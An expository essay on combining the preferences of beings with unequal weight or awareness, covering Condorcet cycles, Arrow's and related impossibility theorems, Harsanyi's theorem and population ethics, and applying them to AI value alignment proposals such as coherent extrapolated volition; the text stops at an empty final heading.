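# Combining the preferences of beings with unequal weights or levels of awareness

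## What it means to combine many preferences into one

Preference aggregation means deriving a single ranking or decision from the preferences of several individuals. It is a central topic of social choice theory, which List's *Social choice theory* (2013) defines as the study of collective decision processes and procedures. Textbook cases usually involve adults with one vote each, and difficulties arise even with three such voters. The problem becomes harder when members differ in what they can feel, how much they know and what they want for one another, as adults, infants, animals and perhaps some future machines do. Someone then has to decide whom to count, how heavily and by what rule.

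Ada, Ben and Cleo own a field together and must put it to one use. Ada ranks an orchard first, a pond second and a meadow third. Ben's order is pond, meadow, orchard, and Cleo's is meadow, orchard, pond. They vote on two options at a time. Ada and Cleo prefer the orchard to the pond, Ada and Ben prefer the pond to the meadow, and Ben and Cleo prefer the meadow to the orchard. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each owner's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

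If "what the group wants" means the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, no option here qualifies. The neighbours can still reach a result by voting on two options at a time, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If they vote between the orchard and the pond first, and then between the winner and the meadow, the meadow wins. If they start with the pond and the meadow, the orchard wins, and if they start with the meadow and the orchard, the pond wins. Cycles need not be common (when three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one), but a procedure still needs a way to handle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* treats the cycle as a sign of a much wider problem with merging preferences, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made precise in his theorem.

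### Preferences, utilities and weights

The votes on the field showed only which of two options each neighbour liked better. Preferences that give only a ranking are ordinal. Cardinal preferences also show how large the gaps between the options are. A utility is a number that represents a preference, with higher numbers for better-liked options. The scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 mean the same thing as ordinal utilities, but they differ as cardinal utilities because the second set puts the first option far above the other two.

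The designer can avoid the cycle by using cardinal utilities. Each neighbour scores the options from 0 to 10, and the designer adds the scores. The designer may also multiply each neighbour's scores by a weight before adding them. The total for an option x is then w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x), where each w is a neighbour's weight and each u(x) is that neighbour's score for x. The option with the highest total wins. The scores below fit the rankings already given.

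| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Cleo | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total, Cleo's weight 1 | 18 | 11 | **19** |
| Total, Cleo's weight 1/4 | **12** | 11 | 11.5 |
| Total, Cleo's weight 1/10 | 10.8 | **11** | 10 |

The meadow wins when the weights are equal. Cleo prefers it to the pond by ten points, while Ada and Ben each prefer the pond by one. If Cleo's weight is cut to a quarter of its original value, the orchard wins, which is her second choice. At a tenth, the pond wins, which is her last. Everyone's preferences are the same in every row, so whoever sets Cleo's weight can pick any of the three outcomes.

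Adding the scores also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one being gains more from a change than another loses. The addition here assumes that one of Cleo's points is worth as much as one of Ada's. If Cleo had scored the options from 0 to 1, the totals would have matched the last row of the table without anyone giving her a lower weight. A designer's promise to weight everyone equally therefore means very little until the scales are fixed too.

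The Pareto principle looks safer. It holds that if everyone counted prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do so too. If all three neighbours would rather have an orchard than a rubbish tip, the tip cannot rank above the orchard. The principle doesn't help with the cycle, because the three neighbours don't all agree on any pair of options in it. What it requires also depends on who counts. Ada and Ben both prefer the pond to the meadow, so if only they count, the pond must rank higher. If Cleo counts as well, the principle no longer requires this.

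### Coherent extrapolated volition

A collective volition is a single set of aims derived from what the members of a group want or would want on reflection. The best-known attempt to define one comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI ought to do, assuming engineers could choose what it did. His answer, usually shortened to CEV, was that it should do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer.

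Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Getting from his decision to his volition requires a model of Fred with that knowledge added, and Yudkowsky calls this step extrapolation.

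The case of the boxes is easy because the informed Fred is almost the same person as the actual one. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code he would want an AI to run. This Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different educations would lead him to write different code. Even so, some of his present wishes are directly relevant. For example, he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips.

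CEV for all of humankind is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more covers the case of Fred's boxes. Thinking faster covers the better plan that another week's thought would have produced. To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, while sincerely believing that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include it. The last condition is included because people form their views in company, and an AI that modelled each person in isolation would get their views wrong.

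This gives one extrapolated volition per person, and these still need to be combined. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not a simple majority vote. Coherence rises with agreement, stronger feelings and more settled convictions, and falls with active disagreement. He planned to discount volitions that are unpredictable (which he called spread), self-contradictory (muddle) or remote from the present person (distance). He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about.

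Where volitions do not cohere, the AI is supposed to hold back. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page on the forum where much of the later discussion took place, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it "should only act on the coherent parts". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard example, in which nearly all humans might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but never agree on pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent the first and leave the second alone. So CEV does not promise a complete ranking of all options, and it can leave some of Condorcet's cycles unresolved. That works for pizza, because each person can have a different topping. But the neighbours have only one field, and leaving it alone still settles how it is used, because it becomes a meadow.

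Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the contest between the 60% and the 10% as a hint at the cardinal way out of Condorcet's cycle, and points out that the designer must then measure how strongly people hold their views and compare that strength between persons. This is difficult when people hold values that they refuse to trade at all. If one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically forbidden and another thinks it is categorically forbidden to restrict how anyone drives, the measured strength could be infinite for both. Capping the numbers would misrepresent both people.

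Yudkowsky wrote in his 2004 essay that it had taken two days to become obsolete. An older edition of LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page said that he considered CEV itself obsolete, a sentence that the April 2026 edition no longer contains. The essay supports a milder reading, since its opening note adds that the text "isn't too far from the mark". He objected that he had confused an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure for asking humanity what arrangement it wants, with a description of an arrangement that would be pleasant to live in. Rules of compromise suit such a description, but in a starting procedure they might block reform, because people would have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise. He therefore made his rules about coherence and influence optional, so the essay has a detailed account of extrapolation but no settled rule for combining the results.

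The later Arbital entry presents CEV as something a project might agree on for its second advanced AI, but as unsuitable for its first, which should perform limited tasks. An AI pursuing CEV would have an open-ended mission with nobody directing it, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

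### Three decisions that come before the procedure

Baum mainly discusses what CEV shares with every other scheme that derives an AI's ethics from the views of a group. The designer of any such scheme has to decide on standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out each member's values) and aggregation (how to combine those values into one view, including any weights).

Baum's plainest examples involve self-driving cars. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives standing to them but not to the other people who have to live with its pollution. If one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast, a record of her driving and a questionnaire about how people should drive will give opposite results, and either could be taken as her true view. Results can differ enormously between methods of measurement. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of the rate at which people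 discount future gains and losses, in which the estimates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. His example for aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. Frequent users had more influence, and a small number of them taught it to be obscene.

Baum argues that the designer cannot leave these decisions to the procedure. A group can vote on who may vote, but someone must already have decided who takes part in that vote and how to count it. Men, who already had the vote, voted to enfranchise women in the United States and elsewhere. Measurement and aggregation raise the same problem, because a procedure needs a way to measure opinions and a way to combine them before it can determine the group's opinion about either.

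Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He writes that one cannot start from a vacuum, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Likewise, people cannot begin by asking how they would define wisdom if they were wiser, because they have to supply the first definition as they are now. But he hopes the starting point can be corrected. The designers need only a starting procedure that is good enough, and the extrapolated volitions can then rewrite it, over several rounds if necessary. He gives the example of who has standing. The first round draws on the humans alive at the time, and their volitions decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next.

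The two positions are compatible about the first round but disagree about whether later rounds would correct a bad start. A small example shows how they might not. Take five humans, two of whom would admit six chimpanzees to the group, and suppose that the chimpanzees' own volitions favour their membership. If the first round counts only humans, the motion to admit the chimpanzees fails by three votes to two, and it fails again in every later round unless somebody's view changes. If the first round counts all eleven, a motion to keep the chimpanzees passes by eight to three, so either starting group votes to keep its own membership. Yudkowsky recognised that different initial definitions might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and accepted this as long as the endpoint was a good place to live. But the beings inside the procedure decide what counts as good enough. Women's suffrage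 is evidence that a narrow electorate sometimes widens itself, though it took men who wanted, or came to want, women to have the vote.

Arbital defends starting with only living humans, arguing that they are a simple and obvious group for people to converge on and that their volitions can add others later if that is right. A reader commenting below the entry disputes that this choice is obvious and lists other schemes someone could argue for, including equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and weight in proportion to a person's present influence in the world.

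### Two senses of awareness

Several of these schemes depend on how aware a being is, which can mean either its sentience or its informedness. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Informedness is how much a being knows and understands about the choice at hand. A cow that grazes the neighbours' field can feel a great deal but understands almost nothing about the choice, while a planning program might hold every fact about the soil and drainage and feel nothing. In Baum's scheme, sentience comes up mainly under standing, as a reason for including animals, and informedness under measurement, where a designer may replace people's actual views with those they would hold after more thought.

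Sentience and informedness call for different treatment because sentience affects whether a being has anything to gain or lose, and perhaps how much, while informedness affects whether what it asks for would actually get it what it wants. Ignorance can often be repaired, but giving an ignorant being less weight doesn't repair it. If the helper counts Fred's request for box A at half strength, Fred is still no nearer to the diamond. Yudkowsky objected that giving wiser people more weight "smacks of disenfranchisement", and he preferred to extrapolate everyone. A lack of sentience can't be repaired in a comparable way, since a stone with perfect information about the field would still have no stake in it.

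The separation is less clear when nobody can supply the missing knowledge. A cow cannot answer a questionnaire, and Baum notes that a designer can learn little from her behaviour or a brain scan without sweeping assumptions about what it is like to be a cow. Someone may have to speak for her and could guess wrong, which makes it uncertain what she wants but does not reduce her suffering.

Baum also records an argument that does not separate the two senses: animals should have less of a vote than humans because humans are more cognitively sophisticated. He observes that the same argument would shrink the human vote if a more sophisticated being, such as a superintelligent AI, joined the group. Whether the human vote should shrink depends on what greater sophistication brings. If it deepens experience, the more sophisticated being has more at stake. If it only improves judgement, the group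 has a reason to ask that being for advice about the field, but the cow still has as much at stake as before.

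## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Majority voting left the three neighbours with a cycle, so a designer might look for a better voting rule. Condorcet and his contemporaries proposed particular rules and studied how each one behaved. In 1951, Arrow instead set out conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet and asked which rules meet them all. He proved that no rule does if there are more than two options.

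### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite group of people. He wanted a rule that turns everyone's rankings of the options into one collective ranking. His five conditions, in their modern form, are as follows.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so a rule for three neighbours has to cover 13³, or 2,197, combinations.
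- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the rule respects unanimous strict preferences, as the Pareto principle requires.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

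Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Other familiar rules, such as the Borda count, give up independence instead. With four options, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters, one of whom ranks the options A, B, C, D while the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

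Whether this is a fault is debatable. Arrow argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that are not available, so collective choices should not depend on them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that independence also excludes information about options that are available. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, independence would have prevented the collective ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore from depending on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot.

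A standard proof of the theorem examines which groups can determine the collective ranking. A group is decisive over a pair of options if the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever every member of the group does, however everyone else ranks them. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive over every pair. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.

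The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose some group can get the orchard ranked above the pond when all its members want this and everyone else wants the reverse. Let the members rank the orchard first, the pond second and the meadow third. Let everyone else put the pond first and rank the orchard and the meadow in any order. The collective ranking puts the orchard above the pond by assumption, and the pond above the meadow because everyone agrees on that, so it must put the orchard above the meadow. By independence, this last result can depend only on how people compare the orchard with the meadow, and those outside the group could compare them in any way. The group is therefore decisive over the orchard and the meadow too, and similar steps extend its power to every other pair.

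The last step uses Condorcet's cycle. Suppose Ada and Ben together are decisive, and the three neighbours rank the options as before. Ada and Ben both prefer the pond to the meadow, so the pond goes above the meadow. If the orchard also goes above the meadow, Ada has prevailed alone, because Ben and Cleo both prefer the meadow. If it doesn't, the pond must be above the orchard, and Ben has prevailed alone, because Ada and Cleo both prefer the orchard. Anyone who prevails alone on one pair is decisive over every pair, so either Ada or Ben is a dictator. In a larger population, the same argument shows that when a decisive group is split in two, one part is decisive without the other. Since the population is finite, repeated splitting ends with a single person.

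A designer who wants to avoid a dictator has to give up one of the other conditions. Relaxing social ordering slightly, so that strict preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, gains little. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule that keeps Arrow's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member can block a ranking that goes against them. Another way to relax the condition is to rank one option above another only when everyone agrees, and leave all other pairs unranked. CEV similarly holds back where volitions do not cohere, but Yudkowsky did not want to give everyone a veto. He wanted strong volitions to outweigh weak ones, which requires more information than rankings contain.

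*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the general lesson that a rule for combining rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many rules do this, but they can produce different winners. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here breaks a majority cycle by dropping the narrowest victory, puts B first. Whoever chooses among these rules can therefore make any of the three options win.

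The designer could also hope that the combinations of rankings that cause trouble never arise. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when the number of voters is odd and the options can be arranged along one line, such as the temperature of a shared pot of porridge, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. List reports that experiments with deliberative polls, which record opinions before and after a group discussion, are consistent with discussion moving people towards such rankings. This offers some support for Yudkowsky's wish to model people as having grown up together, but the evidence comes from humans who can talk to one another. There is much less reason to expect cows and humans to arrange the uses of a field along the same line.

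### Weights and influence

None of Arrow's conditions requires a rule to treat people equally. Non-dictatorship forbids only the most extreme inequality. The theorem therefore already covers rules that give some beings more weight than others, so unequal weighting does not avoid its conclusion.

Under a weighted majority rule, each voter i has a weight wᵢ and casts a vote vᵢ, which is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The first option wins if the sum of wᵢvᵢ over all voters is positive, and the second wins if it is negative. If Ada has a weight of 4, Ben 3 and Cleo 2, the orchard beats the pond by 6 to 3, the pond beats the meadow by 7 to 2, and the meadow beats the orchard by 5 to 4. The cycle remains because any two of the neighbours can outvote the third. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1, the cycle disappears, but only because Ada outvotes the other two combined and her ranking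 always wins. When three voters have weights that cannot produce ties, either one voter has more than half the total weight or any two together do.

Ada has twice Cleo's weight in the first case but no more influence. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence on a choice between two options. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' votes in which this voter's own vote would decide the result. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations.

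| Weights | Combinations that each voter decides | Total to check |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

With weights of 4, 3 and 2, each neighbour decides the result exactly when the other two disagree. In the four-voter case, the voter with weight 2 has the same influence as each voter with weight 1, and the voter with weight 3 has three times as much. A designer who gives a chimpanzee half a human's weight could therefore leave it with equal influence or with none, depending on the other weights. The index is also calculated as if every combination of votes were equally likely, so if two beings always want the same thing, their actual influence will differ from the index.

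Anonymity is the condition that does require equal treatment, which means the result stays the same if voters swap their votes. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain and anonymity, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains a vote. Unequal weights generally violate anonymity, but weights of 4, 3 and 2 don't, because they give the same result as a simple majority in every case.

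A good reason to abandon anonymity in voting is that a vote doesn't show how much the voter has at stake. List describes a 2010 proof by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, with two options, total utility is highest when each vote's weight is proportional to the voter's stake, meaning the difference in the voter's utility between the two outcomes. Between the pond and the meadow, a simple majority of the neighbours chooses the pond, while a vote weighted by stakes chooses the meadow, by Cleo's 10 points to Ada and Ben's 2. A being's weight depends on the pair of options being compared. Between the orchard and the meadow, Cleo's stake is only 2 and Ada's is 10. Weighting every pair in this way never produces a cycle, because it gives the same results as adding up the scores, but the designer must know the scores and compare them between people.

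### Strategic voting and manipulated values

The discussion so far has assumed honest rankings. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voters who may lie. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from submitted rankings, accepts every possible ranking and has at least three possible winners. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

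Ada can gain by voting dishonestly if the neighbours vote first between the orchard and the pond, then between the winner and the meadow. If everyone votes honestly, the orchard wins the first round but loses the second to the meadow, Ada's last choice. If she votes for the pond in the first round, it beats the orchard and then the meadow, and she gets her second choice. People have long known that the Borda count has the same weakness. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

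*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) argues that strategic voting is beneficial when results are judged by total utility, and concludes from this that one of Arrow's conditions is not a reasonable demand. But strategic voting is not beneficial in every vote. Ada's false vote, for example, changes the winner from the meadow, which has a total score of 19, to the pond, which has a total of 11.

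The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to CEV, because the AI models people's volitions instead of asking them to submit rankings. People could still mislead an AI that infers their preferences from their behaviour by acting as if they wanted something else, but an AI that modelled them accurately enough would detect this.

It is less clear whether accurate reading also escapes Arrow's theorem. Independence restricts how a rule may treat different sets of rankings, and an AI that reads everyone's actual preferences has only one set. In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved similar theorems for a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with a requirement that the rule treat two pairs of options alike whenever people's preferences over them follow the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this excludes morally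 relevant facts. Suppose Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself and Peter opposes it. The pattern is the same whether Peter is rich and Paul poor or the reverse, so the rule must approve the transfer in both cases or in neither. A designer can reasonably reject this requirement, but still has to choose a rule before the AI has read anyone's volition. This was Arrow's own reason for wanting a rule that works for any set of rankings.

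Even if an AI could measure people's preferences perfectly, people could still influence which preferences there are to measure. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that shifts a society's combined values towards what the manipulator wants, which includes more than false voting. Designers can manipulate the result by giving standing only to their allies or by asking loaded questions. Once the design is fixed, others can still kill or forcibly assimilate their rivals. Baum imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the combined values of all living humans. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the second country's values. He expects the general prohibition on murder to limit such attempts, but thinks states might go to extremes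 over a sufficiently powerful system.

Past killings also affect the result of a procedure that counts whoever is alive. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples, who tend to give nonhumans and future generations more value for their own sake, would be a much larger share of humanity if there had been no genocide. If AI systems have standing, someone could also add members to the group by copying software. This is especially effective under anonymity, because each copy then counts as much as anyone else.

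Extrapolation could undo some of these manipulations, since a person who holds a view because of propaganda might not hold it if she knew more. But it cannot restore the volitions of people who die before the procedure begins. Baum points out that if only the living have standing, the procedure is not at fault for leaving out someone who has been killed. A designer who wants to condemn the killing needs a standard from outside the procedure, such as existing law or an ethical theory that does not depend on combining people's values. The same standard has to separate bad manipulations from good ones, because teaching ethics also changes what people value.

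### What comparisons between beings make possible

Arrow restricted his rules to rankings because he believed that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". He therefore saw no use for information about how strongly people preferred one option to another. The economist Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to this restriction. In 1970 he rebuilt Arrow's framework with utilities in place of rankings, which let him ask how much information an acceptable rule needs.

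Sen treated two sets of utilities as equivalent if they differ only in ways that carry no information, and required a rule to produce the same collective ranking from equivalent sets. The table lists the main cases, and its last column shows which kinds of rule remain when the designer keeps the utility versions of unrestricted domain, social ordering, Pareto and independence.

| What the utilities show | Changes that carry no information | Rules that remain |
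|---|---|---|
| Each being's ranking | Any rescaling that keeps a being's order, separately for each being | Dictatorship |
| The size of each being's own gaps | A separate multiplier and a separate constant for each being | Dictatorship |
| Who is better off than whom | Any order-preserving rescaling, the same for everyone | Rules about positions, such as putting the worst off first |
| Whose gain is larger | One multiplier for everyone, but a separate constant for each being | Weighted sums |
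| Both who is better off and whose gain is larger | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Sums, worst-off rules and mixtures of them |

The second row is Sen's own theorem, which shows that cardinal utilities alone do not remove the impossibility. As with Cleo's scores earlier, rescaling one being's utilities can change which option has the highest total. Adding utilities is therefore legitimate only if something fixes the size of one being's units relative to everyone else's.

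Comparing gains solves this problem. If a designer can say that Ada gains more than Ben loses, any multiplier has to apply to everyone's scores, so the order of the totals stays the same. Adding a constant to one being's scores also preserves that order, because it raises every option's total equally. However, it can change who is worst off. Each of the neighbours' three options leaves somebody with a score of 0. Adding 5 to all of Cleo's scores raises the lowest score under the pond to 1, while the other two options still leave somebody at 0. A rule that favours the worst off would now choose the pond. To use such a rule, the designer has to compare how well off beings are, not just how much they gain or lose.

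The weights appear in the fourth row. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that if a designer can compare gains but not levels, the remaining rules follow a weighted sum of utilities whenever two options have different weighted totals. The weights may be unequal, and some may be zero. A dictatorship is the extreme case, in which only one being has a positive weight. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had proved in 1977 that adding anonymity, with a slightly stronger Pareto principle, leaves only the sum with equal weights. (Harsanyi's theorem arrives at weighted sums by another route, from preferences over gambles.)

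Anonymity is the condition that forces equal weights, and the other conditions do not favour any set of weights over another. In Sen's framework, anonymity means that the collective ranking would stay the same if two beings exchanged all their utilities. A cow can still have less at stake than a human. If her experiences are fainter, her utilities are smaller, and she has less effect on the total even with a weight of 1. Lowering her weight for the same reason would count the difference twice.

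A voting rule can avoid Arrow's result without comparing welfare. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the old claim that social choice requires such comparisons is false in a narrow sense, but defends a broader version. The Borda count illustrates both points, because it avoids dictatorship without any information about welfare but still treats one step in Ada's ranking as equal to one step in Ben's.

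In 2007, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki pointed out that grading each option as good, acceptable or poor supplies more information than ranking the options, and that ordering options by their middle grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. The method depends on voters meaning the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Three human neighbours might agree on what "acceptable" means, but they could not reach that agreement with a cow.

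### Populations of different sizes

Eckersley (2019) is optimistic about AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that Arrow's theorem follows from two constraints that may not apply to an AI: nobody can compare preferences between individuals, and the rule for combining preferences must give people no reason to lie. The second constraint belongs to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since strategic voting played no part in Arrow's argument. The first is a fair reading of Sen's results, but an AI would still need a sound basis for its comparisons.

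All the results so far assume a fixed group of beings. Eckersley sees a more serious obstacle in theorems about options that differ in how many beings exist. A powerful AI could affect how many beings are born or built, and on a smaller scale, so could a hospital's system for allocating scarce treatment. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems for such choices. The simplest one that Eckersley presents has four conditions.

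- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.
- Inequality aversion: take any well-off population and any two lower levels of welfare. If a large enough crowd at the lowest level joins the well-off population, it is at least as good for all of them to live at the middle level instead.
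- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: raising the welfare of everyone who already exists and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no complete and consistent ranking of populations satisfies all four. Suppose that population P below is the excellent one that the quality condition requires, and that welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 are all very low.

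| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 10,000 people at 100 |
| Q | The same 10,000 at 101, and 990,000 more at 1 |
| R | 1,000,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,000,000 people at 3 |

Dominance addition makes Q at least as good as P. Inequality aversion makes R at least as good as Q if the crowd is large enough (it may need to be larger than 990,000). Egalitarian dominance makes S better than R. S is therefore better than P, which contradicts the quality condition, under which P is at least as good as S.

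Adding up everyone's welfare does not avoid this problem. The totals are 1,000,000 for P, 2,000,000 for both Q and R, and 3,000,000 for S, so a designer who maximises the total has to reject the quality condition and accept the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Maximising the average avoids that conclusion but violates dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in P to 2 in Q even though everyone in P gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.

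One reply is to accept a conclusion that looks bad, as Michael Huemer does in defending the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while there is so little agreement about it. He also rejects setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population would let the total overwhelm the average if new technology allowed far more people to exist.

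Another reply is to have the AI learn its aims from people instead of giving it a formula. Eckersley answers that people comparing the populations two at a time will express the same conflicting judgements, and that any complete ranking the AI learns from them must violate at least one of the conditions. This also applies to a collective volition that ranks all populations. Extrapolation might settle which condition people would give up, so the designer would not have to choose. But only the beings with standing would decide, and Eckersley notes that pooling the preferences of those who already exist may lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

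Eckersley proposes that the AI leave some comparisons undecided. In the loop above, it would have to leave at least two undecided. If it were unsure only how P compares with S, the other three comparisons would still imply that S is better, settling the question. It could instead be unsure both how P compares with S and whether adding the crowd to P makes things worse.

The AI could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a loop of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more. This uncertainty avoids the contradiction, but the AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or investigate further, but concedes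 that none of these is ideal.

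## Putting different beings' preferences on one scale

Sen's framework shows which rules a designer can use once gains can be compared between beings. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi started from a different question, how individuals and groups should choose between gambles, and arrived at weighted sums of utilities. His theorem is the best-known argument for adding up utilities, but it does not settle how much a unit of each being's utility should count.

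### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery gives each option some probability. Suppose Ada can choose either the pond for certain or a lottery between the orchard, which she likes best, and the meadow, which she likes least. If she is indifferent when the orchard has a 10% chance, her utility for the pond is a tenth of the way up from the meadow to the orchard. This fits her scores of 10 for the orchard, 1 for the pond and 0 for the meadow. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose ranking of lotteries satisfies a few axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility, the average of such scores weighted by probability. The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking, no sudden jumps as probabilities change, and independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses their order. A person's choices then determine her utilities,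 except that all of them can be multiplied by the same positive number or have the same constant added.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state Harsanyi's theorem with three assumptions.

- Expected utility: each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, and so does the collective ranking.
- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective ranking, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the collective ranking puts it higher.
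- Independent prospects: for each individual, there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not.

The collective utility of a lottery p must then be w₁u₁(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c, where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive and c is a constant. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, which beings with different knowledge may not do.

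The proof starts with the Pareto condition, which makes the collective indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Collective utility can therefore depend only on the individual utilities. In a half-and-half mix of two lotteries, each individual's utility is the average of their utilities for the two. Collective utility is averaged in the same way, because the collective ranking obeys the same axioms. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportion, and a function that preserves averages like this must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive because a change that benefits one individual and leaves everyone else indifferent has to count as an improvement.

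An AI that tried to protect the worse off directly would break one of these assumptions. Suppose it scores each outcome by the lower of Ada's and Ben's utilities and maximises the expected score. The orchard gives Ada 10 and Ben 0, the pond gives Ada 1 and Ben 10, and a vegetable patch would give them 4 each. The AI scores the patch at 4 and a coin toss between the orchard and the pond at only 0.5, so it chooses the patch. But Ada expects 5.5 from the toss and Ben expects 5, so both would prefer the toss. If the AI instead maximised the lower of their expected utilities, it would choose the toss. But it would then rank a mixture above both of the outcomes in it, which violates independence.

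The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they mean nothing until someone fixes a unit of utility, since multiplying Cleo's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten changes no total. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that the weights need not stay the same when anyone's preferences change. The theorem covers one set of individual preferences at a time, and shows only that an acceptable collective ranking can be described afterwards as a weighted sum.

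### Should CEV maximise a weighted sum?

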